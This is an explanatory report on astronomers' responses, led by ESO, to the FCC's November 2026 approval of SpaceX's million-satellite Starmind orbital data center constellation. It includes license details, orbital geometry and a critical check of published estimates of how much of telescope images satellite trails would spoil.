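# How the European Southern Observatory and other astronomers responded to the FCC's approval of SpaceX's Starmind satellites

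## What is Starmind, and what did the FCC approve?

Starmind is a system of up to one million satellites that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to run as data centers in orbit. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses commercial use of the radio spectrum, authorized SpaceX to deploy it. Astronomers have objected, including the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the professional body for US astronomers, and the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organization that runs some of the world's largest telescopes in Chile. They fear that so many large, sunlit satellites will spoil telescope images, add radio noise and change the look of the night sky.

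SpaceX applied for the license on 30 January 2026 under the name SpaceX Orbital Data Center system, which filings and studies from the first half of the year also use. The name Starmind came in June, according to Wall's *Another 'Star' is born* (2026). The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole energy output of its star. SpaceX gave a more practical reason in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March to answer its critics. It said that demand for AI computing is surging and that orbit offers plentiful solar energy and a way to get rid of heat.

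### A data center in near-constant sunlight

Like a data center on the ground, an orbital data center holds processors, receives work and sends back results, but it differs in power and cooling. Solar arrays on the satellite supply the electricity. The satellite needs no cooling water, but it has to radiate its heat as infrared light from large panels because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, attributes the lack of cooling water to the cold of space, which is only part of the explanation.

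SpaceX wants the satellites in constant sunlight because their processors need power to run, and batteries to run them in the dark are heavy. A satellite 500 km up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and, in an ordinary orbit, can spend more than a third of that time in the Earth's shadow. A sun-synchronous terminator orbit avoids most of that shadow. The terminator is the line between day and night, and a satellite that follows it crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, with the Sun always off to one side.

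Such an orbit would normally lose its alignment with the Sun as the Earth travels around it. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge prevents this by slowly turning the plane of the orbit. At the right inclination (the angle between the orbit and the equator), the plane turns by just under one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun. At 500 km that inclination is about 97.4 degrees, so the satellite passes nearly over the poles. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, satellites at 500 km still pass through the Earth's shadow around one solstice, for up to roughly 20 minutes per orbit, while higher satellites spend less time in shadow.

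SpaceX calls its first satellite design AI1. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026), the version shown in June was 70 m across and 20 m tall, wider than a Boeing 747-8. It would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 at peak, about what a single rack of current AI servers draws, so each satellite amounts to one rack plus the equipment needed to run it in space.

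By October the design had grown. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, reported that Musk wrote that each satellite's arrays would generate more than 250 kilowatts, about 20% more than the International Space Station. Musk was replying to a post that gave the satellite's span as more than 75 m, compared with about 11 m for SpaceX's Starlink V1.5 internet satellites, 30 m for the V2 Mini and 60 m for the V3. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives Starmind's span as 70 to 75 m.

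The area of these structures matters more to astronomers than their span. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and good solar cells turn 20 to 30% of that into electricity. A 250-kilowatt array therefore needs roughly 600 to 900 square meters of panel, or one and a half to two basketball courts, all facing the Sun. TechSpot reports that the June design also has up to 110 square meters of radiators. If both faces radiate, they would have to run at roughly 50°C to shed 120 kilowatts. Infrared telescopes would detect that heat, which the AAS has raised as a separate concern.

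### What the order grants

The FCC's Space Bureau, which handles satellite licenses, authorized Starmind in order DA 26-1273. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, describes it as a 14-page order with conditions. In the same order, the bureau denied petitions against the application from the AAS and two rival satellite operators, Viasat and Amazon's Kuiper Systems. The FCC treated harm to astronomy as outside its jurisdiction.

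The FCC approved a narrower range of orbits than SpaceX had requested. In its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, the engineering annex to the application, SpaceX requested orbits anywhere between 500 and 2,000 km, at 30-degree and sun-synchronous inclinations. The order permits six shells (narrow bands of altitude), each with its own inclination, and the highest reaches 1,002 km. Any calculation based on the full range requested therefore includes orbits that SpaceX is not currently allowed to use.

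A shell's altitude also determines whether SpaceX may start filling it. The cutoff is 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The inclinations below are those physically required for a sun-synchronous orbit at each altitude.

| Permitted shells | Altitude | Sun-synchronous inclination at that height | Debris plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lower shells | Between 500 and 600 km | 97.4° to 97.8° | Accepted |
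| Four upper shells | Between 686 and 1,002 km | 98.1° to 99.5° | SpaceX must file a final plan before deployment |

A debris plan explains how an operator will keep its satellites from colliding or breaking up, and how it will remove them when they stop working. For the four upper shells, SpaceX must apply to modify its license and include the final plan in that application. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, points out that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of the satellites above 600 km. So although the FCC has authorized a million satellites, for now SpaceX can deploy only the small share that would fly in the two lower shells.

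The main unresolved issue is how SpaceX will dispose of the satellites. The FCC normally requires a dead satellite in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km, to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX asked for permission to instead raise some satellites into orbits above 2,000 km, where they would stay for more than 200 years, or send them into orbit around the Sun. Its engineers argued that this would keep old satellites from passing through the crowded lower orbits a second time and would limit the effect of so many reentries on the atmosphere. The Space Bureau deferred the request, and SpaceX must justify any alternative to reentry before it launches the satellites concerned.

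The radio part of the license is narrow because the satellites will hardly use radio. They will pass data by laser to one another and to Starlink satellites, which will relay it to the ground. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use 18.8–19.3 GHz from satellite to ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz from ground to satellite. (The FCC's February notice gave the lower edge of the first band as 18.3 GHz, but SpaceX's own filing has 18.8.) SpaceX may use these bands only for backup and emergency contact, to track a satellite, check its condition and send it commands. It must accept interference from other licensed users and stop transmitting if it causes any. These terms cover deliberate signals, but radio astronomers worry more about the radio noise that leaks from a satellite's electronics.

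### The deadlines, and why a million is a ceiling

SpaceX had asked the FCC to exempt it from any deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four. Only satellites working in their assigned orbits count toward these deadlines. The right-hand column below shows the average pace SpaceX would need to meet each deadline if it had only just met the previous one.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average pace since the previous deadline |
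|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

The first deadline requires almost nothing, but meeting the last would take nearly 700 new satellites a day. SpaceX also posted no bond, which new FCC rules don't require in a case like this. An operator forfeits its bond if it fails to build what it has licensed. The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. Twice a year, the company must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often they had to move to avoid other objects.

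The license costs SpaceX little to hold, then, and the figure of one million is best read as an upper limit rather than a forecast. There are good reasons to doubt that SpaceX will come near it. The plan depends on the giant rocket Starship, which had reached orbit twice by the end of November. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have so far approved or cleared. (Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the losing petitioners, but the launch count doesn't depend on that.) Jin gives estimates of 30 to 50 satellites per flight. If every one of those launches carried 50 Starmind satellites and nothing else, SpaceX could put up about 7,250 a year. At that rate, a million would take nearly 140 years, and SpaceX would miss even the 100,000 due in 2035. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most.

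However, regulators can approve more launches, and SpaceX plans to start before 2033, flying prototypes in early 2027 and beginning mass production by the end of that year. Eight years at 7,250 satellites a year would still come to 58,000, far fewer than the license allows but several times the number of working satellites in orbit today.

About 14,000 to 16,000 active satellites are in orbit today. Grossman (2026), in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, cites the newspaper *The Independent* as reporting that SpaceX's Starlink has about 11,000 satellites and that Musk controls two-thirds of all active ones. A full Starmind would multiply today's total by 60 or 70. Starlink is also a useful precedent for interpreting the license. SpaceX plans 42,000 Starlink satellites and, seven years after the first large launch, has roughly a quarter of them in orbit. Even so, Starlink is by far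 the largest constellation (a group of satellites run as one system) ever built.

SpaceX's limit also does not cap the industry as a whole. Smith notes that the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Five are American and will need their own FCC approval.

### Why satellites shine at night

Satellites carry no lamps. They shine by reflecting sunlight, and they go on shining after dark because at their height the Sun has not yet set. The higher the satellite, the longer this lasts. One that is straight overhead at height *h* stays in sunlight until the Sun has sunk *d* degrees below the observer's horizon, where

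cos *d* = *R* / (*R* + *h*)

and *R* is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 km. At 500 km this gives 22 degrees, at 1,000 km 30 degrees and at 2,000 km 40 degrees. The Sun sinks by 15 degrees an hour at most, near the equator, and more slowly elsewhere. A satellite overhead therefore stays lit for at least an hour and a half after sunset at 500 km, two hours at 1,000 km and two hours and forty minutes at 2,000 km. The same happens in reverse before sunrise.

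Astronomers count the sky as fully dark once the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon, at least 72 minutes after sunset. Near the equator, satellites overhead at 500 km reflect sunlight for only about 15 minutes of full darkness each evening, compared with about 50 minutes at 1,000 km. This difference is the basis for the AAS's objection that larger satellites in higher orbits could stay bright for longer.

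The Earth's shadow hardly ever reaches satellites that follow the terminator, so they don't fade out in mid-sky as others do. They disappear only when the Earth's rotation carries the observer far enough from the terminator for them to sink below the horizon. On average over the year, that happens when the Sun is about 22 degrees below the horizon for satellites at 500 km and 30 degrees for those at 1,000 km. They are therefore concentrated in the hours after dusk and before dawn. A satellite inclined at 30 degrees crosses the night side of the Earth and goes dark there, as satellites ordinarily do.

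Astronomers measure how bright a satellite looks in magnitudes, with larger numbers for fainter objects. The brightest stars are near magnitude 0, and the faintest that a sharp-eyed person can see under a perfect sky are near 7. Astronomers ask operators to keep their satellites fainter than magnitude 7. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5, the fifth root of 100. A satellite of magnitude 5 therefore looks about six times as bright as one of magnitude 7, since 2.5 × 2.5 is a little over 6.

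A satellite's magnitude also depends on its distance. To compare satellites at different heights, astronomers often calculate how bright each would look overhead at a standard distance of 550 km. A satellite at 1,000 km is 1.8 times as far away, and brightness falls with the square of distance, so it looks 3.3 times fainter, a difference of 1.3 magnitudes. Putting Starmind in the upper shells would therefore make each satellite dimmer but keep it in view for longer.

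## What did ESO and other astronomers say after the approval?

On 25 November, the day of the approval, the AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It objected mainly that Starmind would undermine decades of federal investment in astronomical facilities and make it harder for astronomers and the public to study and enjoy the night sky (statement quoted at length in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026) also quotes the AAS as saying it was "gravely concerned about the future of federally funded astronomical research".

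The emphasis on federal money suits the audience, a US agency that had just presented its decision as good for America. US taxpayers also have a lot at stake because they paid for most of the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs wide areas of sky with the largest digital camera ever built. Wide images catch more satellite trails than narrow ones, and Brogan reports that, by ESO's calculations, satellites could make most of Rubin's images unusable for several hours a night.

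The AAS also said the satellites would be "larger (and therefore brighter)" and would stay visible for longer, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). The longer visibility follows from the height of the orbits, but a larger satellite is not necessarily brighter. A big panel that is dark or seen edge-on can look fainter than a small one that faces the observer.

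The AAS asked the FCC to consider optical and infrared astronomy whenever it assesses a satellite application, because no other licensing agency can do so. Reflected sunlight and waste heat are not radio transmissions, so a satellite can meet every condition of its radio license and still ruin a telescope image. Spectrum rules already give radio astronomers some protection, which is probably why the AAS named only optical and infrared astronomy here. Grossman, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the AAS was also concerned about collisions and about air pollution from launches and reentries.

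### How the FCC, SpaceX and others reacted that day

FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced the approval on X as a "historic first" that would extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence", and said in a separate statement that it "opens a bold new frontier". Musk replied to Carr's post, saying the system would be a "great asset to America and the world". Neither man was responding to the astronomers. The FCC and SpaceX did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for further comment that day. The FCC came closest to answering the astronomers in its order, where it found that Starmind "serves the public interest" and dismissed environmental concerns as outside its authority.

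Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, told the Associated Press that a million data-center satellites were "a fantasy" and that "it's not going to happen". Becker's main reason was the difficulty of shedding heat in a vacuum, though radiators of the size SpaceX plans could cool each satellite's one rack of servers. Becker allowed that many small satellites might shed the heat between them, though at great expense and difficulty. Becker's other objections included a possible cascade of collisions and "pollution of the night sky to the naked eye".

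DarkSky International, a nonprofit that campaigns against light pollution, reported the approval in an update to *A million satellites?* (2026), a web page where the group has asked the public since March to sign an open letter to SpaceX. In December, DarkSky added a banner with four ways to speak up about the million satellites to its campaign page, *Take action to protect the night*.

Environmental groups attacked how the FCC reached its decision. Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) quotes Tim Whitehouse of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a nonprofit that supports government workers, who called the approval "reckless". Whitehouse said the FCC should have considered pollution, debris and harm to wildlife before granting approval. Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental law group Earthjustice, said US law requires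 the FCC to consider such risks and accused it of hiding its failure to do so with "a holiday filing". The FCC released the approval on the eve of Thanksgiving.

### ESO's statement of 27 November

ESO issued its statement, release eso2614, on Friday 27 November. Ancsy (2026), in *Bírálta az egymillió SpaceX-műhold engedélyezését az ESO csillagászati szervezet*, had reported it by that afternoon, using copy from the Hungarian news agency MTI that dated it to that Friday. Several copies and reports carry later dates. The press-release service WebWire reposted the statement on 2 December, and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026) appeared on 4 December.

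Andreas Kaufer, ESO's director general, said that the project "as approved" would have profound consequences for astronomy and "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet". He said ESO had demonstrated both effects in a technical analysis and raised them with the FCC. ESO based its submission to the FCC on that analysis, a peer-reviewed study led by ESO's Olivier Hainaut. It worked on the submission with the UK's Royal Astronomical Society and the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body for professional astronomers.

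Hainaut's team published the study months before the FCC narrowed the permitted orbits, so "as approved" slightly overstates what the study shows. However, the FCC did not reduce the number of satellites, and that number is central to ESO's argument.

ESO also warned that astronomers would find it harder to observe distant galaxies, some Earth-like planets around other stars, and asteroids that might hit the Earth. The warning covered "planned constellations, including SpaceX's data centres", not only Starmind. *Beyond the limit*, ESO's July announcement of the study, gives a total of more than 1.7 million proposed satellites, some of them extremely bright. They include mirrors that Reflect Orbital, a California startup, wants to use to shine sunlight onto the ground at night. Starmind accounts for more than half of the satellites but none of the mirrors, so SpaceX can't be blamed for all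 of the predicted loss.

Satellites would hide faint objects in two ways. Brogan quotes Hainaut as saying that a satellite leaves a bright streak across the image, "zapping whatever is behind it". A great many satellites also brighten the sky background, much as city lights do, which hides the faintest objects even where there is no trail. Timing is a particular problem for asteroid hunters, who have to look low above the horizon soon after dusk or shortly before dawn to find asteroids that approach from the Sun's side of the sky. Satellites in terminator orbits are most numerous at those times.

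In the release, ESO acknowledged that SpaceX and other companies are making their satellites fainter, but said that the number of trails "will go beyond what can be mitigated".

A rough calculation supports ESO on this. A satellite at the astronomers' limit of magnitude 7 is about 16 million times as bright as a distant galaxy of magnitude 25. If the satellite passes in front of the galaxy while overhead at 550 km, it crosses one arcsecond of sky (a 3,600th of a degree, roughly the width of the galaxy's blurred image) in about a 2,800th of a second. In a five-minute exposure, the galaxy shines on that spot for about 850,000 times as long as the satellite does, but the satellite still leaves nearly 20 times as much light there.

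Engineers would have to dim the satellite by another three magnitudes just to bring the two level. Astronomers can mask the trail with software or repeat the exposure, but masking discards part of the image and repeating uses more telescope time. Both remedies work well when trails are rare, but less well as their number grows. Brogan reports that, in ESO's study, the Very Large Telescope (VLT), ESO's main observatory in Chile, could lose up to 28% of its field of view.

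### The claims ESO took from others

ESO's warnings about radio noise, air pollution and collisions don't come from Hainaut's study. For the warning about radio noise, ESO linked to the AAS press statement from two days earlier, even though ESO helps run ALMA, a large array of radio dishes in Chile. The statement shows that astronomers are worried, but it doesn't measure how much radio noise a Starmind satellite would leak.

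ESO supported its claims about air pollution and collisions with a link to a paper that Aaron Boley and Michael Byers published in *Scientific Reports* in 2021, when Starlink was the largest constellation SpaceX had proposed. The paper is good evidence that large constellations can cause these problems, but not of how bad they would be with a million satellites. ESO's own expertise is in telescopes, so its claims about trails and faint objects deserve more weight than its claims about pollution and collisions. Press coverage has not always made this distinction. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's headline names three harms, and ESO relied on other researchers' work for two of them, pollution and collisions.

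ESO illustrated the release with a picture of the sky over the Atacama Desert, with so many bright lines that they almost hide the stars. CNN Chile's *Un millón de satélites en órbita* (2026) used the picture to explain the local stakes. ESO runs the VLT in that desert and is building the Extremely Large Telescope nearby, which will be the largest optical and infrared telescope in the world.

The picture contains no Starmind satellites. It combines images taken over one hour on 15 October 2025, whereas someone in the desert that night would have seen only the few satellites crossing at any one moment. A few of the lines are aircraft, recognizable by the dots their flashing lights leave, according to the caption in sorae's *国際天文学連合が「天文学への脅威」と声明発表 SpaceXの衛星100万機計画承認を受けて* (2026). The picture fairly represents what today's satellites can do to a long, wide exposure.

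### Michael Brown's article and the IAU's statement

The astronomer Michael Brown criticised the approval in an article for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the general public. He blamed the decision on a satellite boom, an AI bubble and the Trump administration's "disregard for environmental regulation", and objected that the FCC had declined to require a further environmental review. Deccan Chronicle carried the article on 28 November as *Musk Gets Nod for 1 Million Satellites* (2026), and Information Age reprinted it on 3 December as *How Elon Musk's 1 million AI satellites would impact the sky* (2026).

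Brown described the future sky more vividly than ESO did, but with less support. Brown wrote that the satellites would be "brighter than any star" in the early evening, with hundreds above the horizon wherever the observer stood. The only evidence Brown gave for the brightness is that each satellite would be 75 m wide, which is not enough to establish how bright they would look.

The figure of hundreds, on the other hand, looks much too low for a complete Starmind. The share of a shell of satellites that is above an observer's horizon at any moment is

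*h* / 2(*R* + *h*)

where *h* is again the satellites' height and *R* the Earth's radius. That comes to 3.6% at 500 km and 6.8% at 1,000 km. If a million satellites were spread evenly around the globe, between 36,000 and 68,000 of them would be above the horizon at once. With satellites in terminator orbits, the real number would be higher around dusk and dawn and far lower in the middle of the night. Many would also be too low or too faint to notice. Brown may have meant only those that a person could easily see.

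Brown also estimated the traffic that a million satellites would create, which the 2021 paper could not have included. If each satellite lasts five years, as Starlink satellites do, SpaceX would have to launch roughly 500 a day to keep the number up and dispose of as many old ones (the exact figure is nearly 550). Most of the discarded satellites would presumably burn up in the atmosphere and leave behind metals such as aluminum, whose oxide can damage the ozone layer.

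Brown pointed out that SpaceX already steers Starlink satellites away from collisions, but can't steer one that has failed. If one Starmind satellite in a hundred failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 uncontrolled objects, almost as many as there are Starlink satellites today.

In its own statement on 2 December, the IAU called SpaceX's plan a threat to astronomy and expressed concern about both observations and the night sky, according to the Japanese space news site Sorae. The IAU also recommended limits on the brightness and number of satellites and asked for international talks. It had worked with ESO on the earlier submission to the FCC, so its agreement with ESO is not an independent check on the calculations, but it does extend the objection well beyond the countries that fund ESO's telescopes.

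### What each group wants, and from whom

The critics broadly agree about the harm, but they have taken their requests to different places.

| Group | Date of response | Whom it wants to act | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAS | 25 November | The FCC | Consideration of optical and infrared astronomy in satellite licensing |
| DarkSky | 25 November | The public and SpaceX | Signatures on its open letter to the company |
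| Earthjustice and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility | By 30 November | The FCC | A proper look at environmental risks before licensing |
| ESO | 27 November | Governments together | International mechanisms to assess projects that affect the whole world |
| IAU | 2 December | Governments together | Limits on satellites' brightness and number, and international talks |

The AAS's request would not require a new institution, and it could still affect Starmind, because the FCC must rule again before SpaceX can fill the four upper shells. But the FCC says it has no jurisdiction over astronomy. If that is correct, the AAS needs Congress to change the law. Even then, the FCC could protect telescopes only from the satellites it licenses.

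An environmental review would cover the atmosphere and wildlife as well as astronomy. Whitehouse and other critics have in mind the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the effects of a decision before making it, but does not require them to choose the least harmful option. A review could delay Starmind and add better evidence to the record, but the FCC could still approve the satellites afterwards.

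ESO has less reason to turn to the US government, because it belongs to 16 European states, its telescopes are in Chile, and none of those countries had a vote on the license. Kaufer therefore argued that the night sky is a "global common good" and that the world needs international mechanisms "capable of assessing" projects that affect it. This is a modest request on its face, because a body that can assess a project can't necessarily stop it. ESO did not ask the FCC to withdraw the license, and it did not repeat its own study's recommendation that no more than 100,000 satellites orbit the Earth, all too faint to see with the naked eye. SpaceX would reach that number on its own by meeting its 2035 deadline.

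The IAU's request is the more concrete of the two, and the IAU is right to ask for limits on both brightness and numbers. A brightness cap would protect the naked-eye view and prevent the worst damage to detectors, but it would do little to reduce the number of trails. SpaceX could in principle meet it with a million faint satellites. Only a cap on the number of satellites would address ESO's point about mitigation. SpaceX would find that cap harder to accept, because it can darken its satellites without changing its business plan.

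## How much of a telescope image would satellite trails spoil?

ESO's estimate that the VLT could lose up to 28% of its field of view comes from Hainaut (2026), *Large or bright satellite constellations*, published in *Astronomy & Astrophysics*. That figure is a worst case, for one direction at one time of night. For more typical conditions early in the night, Hainaut calculated losses of 6 to 16%. These figures are still reasonable for the orbits the FCC authorized, though they may be too low because the satellites are so large. The losses he calculated for late in the night do not apply, because satellites in the authorized orbits would by then be in the Earth's shadow. Losses in twilight would be greater than his model implies.

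### From orbits to trails

Hainaut started from a list of planned shells, each with an altitude, an inclination and a number of satellites, and spread the satellites evenly along their orbits. For a given date and time, he kept only the satellites that could leave a trail, discarding those in the Earth's shadow or below the observatory's horizon.

He used a formula that he and two colleagues published in 2022 to calculate the average number of satellites per square degree in each part of the sky, rather than following a million satellites one by one. The full Moon covers about a fifth of a square degree. The formula averages over every position the satellites could have along their orbits, so the result doesn't depend on any one arrangement.

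A satellite leaves a trail if it crosses the camera's field at any moment while the shutter is open. For a long exposure with a narrow field, the number of trails is roughly

*n* = *σ* × *a* × *ω* × *t*

where *σ* is the number of satellites per square degree, *a* the width of the field in degrees, *ω* the satellites' apparent speed in degrees per second and *t* the exposure time in seconds.

If each trail has a width *w* and runs right across the image, it covers a share *w*/*a* of the area. Multiplying the two gives the field-of-view loss, the average share of an image's area that trails spoil:

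loss = *σ* × *ω* × *t* × *w*

The share of an image lost to trails does not depend on the width of the field, because a wider camera catches more trails but each one covers a smaller part of the picture. Doubling the exposure time doubles the share lost.

### What FORS2 would lose

Hainaut applied the method to FORS2, a camera on the VLT that he chose to represent ordinary cameras on large telescopes. He assumed a 300-second exposure and trails 5 arcseconds wide. The camera's field is 6 arcminutes (360 arcseconds) on a side, so one trail spoils 5/360 of the image, or 1.4%.

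With the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon, about an hour and 40 minutes after sunset, the model has 0.58 sunlit satellites per square degree overhead. They would leave 4.27 trails per exposure and spoil 5.9% of the image. At 30 degrees above the horizon, in the direction of the Sun, the density rises to 1.6 per square degree because the telescope looks through the shell at a slant. Each exposure would then have 11.5 trails, which would spoil 16% of the image. Astronomers make most observations more than 30 degrees above the horizon, so these two cases cover the usual range.

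Hainaut added up the trails as if they never overlapped. If the trails fall at random, overlaps reduce the 16% to about 15% and the peak of 28% to about 24%, which is too little to change the conclusion.

He also assumed that each satellite has a magnitude of 7 at 550 km, the astronomers' limit, and noted that this may be optimistic for such large spacecraft. The assumption makes little difference for FORS2. Even the faintest trail in the model would register about as strongly as a star of magnitude 24.5, and FORS2 can detect stars as faint as magnitude 25.8. A satellite 100 times as bright would leave a trail only twice as wide in Hainaut's model. Brightness matters more for the Rubin Observatory's camera, because a bright trail can saturate its detector.

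The loss peaks at 28% when the Sun is 36 degrees below the horizon, about two hours and 40 minutes after sunset at the equinoxes. The point 30 degrees above the horizon then passes through a crowded band of satellites. These bands form because satellites in tilted orbits spend more time near the northernmost and southernmost points of their paths, where they turn back toward the equator. A loss of 28% corresponds to about 20 trails per image, which is fewer than two dozen, although ESO wrote of "dozens" in its July announcement.

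In the model, losses stay above 1% until the Sun is 60 degrees below the horizon. At the VLT's latitude, the Sun gets that low for only two hours of a spring or autumn night and four hours of a winter night, and never in summer.

Hainaut compared these losses with those observatories already accept. The VLT loses less than 3% of its observing time to technical faults and about 10% to weather. He treated 3% as the most that satellites could acceptably add. He called losses of 3 to 30% "bad" and anything higher "disastrous", so the peak loss is just below the "disastrous" range.

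The comparison is useful but slightly overstates the satellites' effect. The figures for faults and weather are long-run averages, whereas 28% is a momentary peak and even 16% applies to an unfavorable direction. Trails also spoil part of nearly every image, whereas a storm closes the telescope for whole nights. Which of these an astronomer would prefer may depend on the project.

For comparison, Hainaut ran the same calculation for about 64,500 satellites in five internet constellations, including Starlink. FORS2 would lose 0.1% straight overhead and 0.6% at 30 degrees, which he considered manageable. Fewer satellites are in orbit today, and his summary for ESO was "Until now we have managed, but it's getting worse". Observations at Xinglong Observatory in China support this. *Impact of Satellite Constellations on Observations with the 80-cm Telescope* (2026), a study of two telescopes there,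 found that a growing number of images have trails, especially those from the wide-field telescope, but that the trails have not yet severely compromised the science.

### How wide would a trail be?

The loss is proportional to the trail's width, so the choice of 5 arcseconds matters a good deal. That width is reasonable for a small satellite. The atmosphere blurs the trail by somewhat under an arcsecond at a good site. The telescope adds more blur because it is focused on the stars, and satellites are close enough to be out of focus. An 8-meter mirror adds about 1.7 arcseconds for a satellite 1,000 km away. The rest of the 5 arcseconds allows for the trail's faint edges.

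But a Starmind satellite is large enough to widen the trail. Its 75 m span measures about 15 arcseconds at a distance of 1,000 km. If the satellite flew with its long side across its direction of travel, the trail would be three times as wide as Hainaut assumed, and his overhead loss would rise from 6% to about 18%. If it flew lengthwise, the trail's width would depend on the satellite's height instead. The June design's height of 20 m measures about 4 arcseconds, so Hainaut's figure would be roughly right. How SpaceX orients the satellites could therefore change the loss by a factor of about three, even if their number and brightness stayed the same.

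Astronomers may also discard more than the visible trail. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect on the Rubin Observatory. They removed a strip 20 arcseconds wide for an ordinary trail and 100 arcseconds wide for one that saturates the detector, widths they described as conservative. With 20-arcsecond strips, FORS2 would lose about 24% of each image of the sky overhead, four times Hainaut's figure.

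### Do the modeled orbits match the license?

Hainaut said the modeled satellites fly no higher than 1,000 km, which would closely match the license. However, the results don't fit that description.

One of the paper's sky maps shows more than eight trails crossing each FORS2 image taken directly overhead when the Sun is 35 degrees below the horizon. But an overhead satellite at 1,000 km goes dark once the Sun is 30 degrees down, and it would have to be more than 1,400 km up to still be sunlit at 35 degrees.

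The satellites' speed also suggests that the calculation included orbits above 1,000 km. The 4.27 trails in the overhead example imply that satellites cross the sky there at about a quarter of a degree per second. A satellite at 1,000 km moves at about 0.42 degrees per second, and it would have to be at roughly 1,650 km to appear that slow. Most likely, Hainaut's input included satellites up to 2,000 km, the top of the range that SpaceX requested.

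The difference matters most late at night. A satellite that appears 30 degrees above the horizon toward the Sun is over ground about 1,300 km nearer to daylight than the observer, so it stays lit longer than one overhead. At an altitude of 1,002 km, it goes dark when the Sun is 42 degrees below the observer's horizon. While the Sun is lower than that, no satellite in an authorized orbit can leave a sunlit trail in an image taken more than 30 degrees above the horizon, however many satellites there are. The table compares the resulting hours with those in Hainaut's model, for the VLT's latitude.

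| Time of year | Hours of full darkness | Hours with losses below 1% in Hainaut's model | Hours with no sunlit satellite above 30 degrees, under the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwinter | 10.7 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Equinoxes | 9.3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Midsummer | 7.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

So astronomers would keep more than half of the dark hours in winter and around the equinoxes, but midsummer nights would still be almost entirely exposed to trails. The 28% peak would also shrink, because with the Sun 36 degrees below the horizon, only the satellites orbiting near 1,000 km would still be lit at that point in the sky.

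The estimated early-night loss holds up better after the correction. About half of the satellites would fly in orbits inclined at 30 degrees, which concentrates them near 30 degrees north and south. At the VLT's latitude of 24.6 degrees south, these satellites would be about 2.3 times as dense as their global average. Half a million of them, divided equally between altitudes near 700 and 960 km, would leave about five trails in a 300-second exposure pointed overhead. That is slightly more than Hainaut's 4.27, even without counting the satellites in terminator orbits.

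### What the terminator satellites would do

Hainaut also simplified the orbits of those remaining satellites. He noted that half a million of them would follow the terminator and be above the horizon only during twilight, but to estimate the effect of a million satellites, he spread this half over ordinary orbits all around the globe. His estimate therefore includes too many satellites at night and too few during twilight, when they would be most numerous.

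When a ring of satellites 1,000 km up passes directly overhead, about a sixth of them are above the horizon, compared with about a fifteenth of satellites spread evenly around the globe. Rings high in the sky therefore put about two and a half times as many satellites in view as Hainaut's arrangement does, and crowd them into narrower bands.

Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) modeled these rings in *Rings in the Sky* using two computer programs they wrote separately, and the results agreed. They used SpaceX's updated design, whose listed orbits add up to nearly 1.2 million satellites, although the stated total is one million. At 6 p.m. local solar time in midwinter, an observer at 30 degrees latitude would have more than 100,000 sunlit satellites above the horizon.

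The season matters because the rings stay near the 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. positions all year, while the time of sunset changes. The rings are highest at 6 p.m., when it is already getting dark in winter but still light in summer. At the VLT, rings near 1,000 km would be roughly 25 to 55 degrees above the horizon when full darkness begins in midwinter. At the equinoxes they would be at about 10 to 25 degrees, too low for most observations, and in midsummer they would have set or nearly set. The terminator satellites would therefore spoil the start and end of winter nights, which would otherwise be the best of the year.

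The simulation by Jangid and colleagues most closely matches the license. They placed 998,240 satellites in orbits between 686 and 1,002 km, the same limits as the four upper shells, with about half in terminator orbits. They then calculated which satellites would cross each 30-second exposure in a year of planned Rubin observations, and whether each one would be in sunlight. This method is more direct than Hainaut's because it uses a real observing plan instead of a few representative directions.

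They found that about 180,000 satellites would cross Rubin's images on an average night, but that only about 60,000 would be sunlit. Over the year, about 20% of images would contain at least one sunlit trail. On some nights the share would exceed 80%. The losses are very uneven:

| Rubin images, with the full constellation | Result |
|---|---|
| Images that lose no pixels | 82% |
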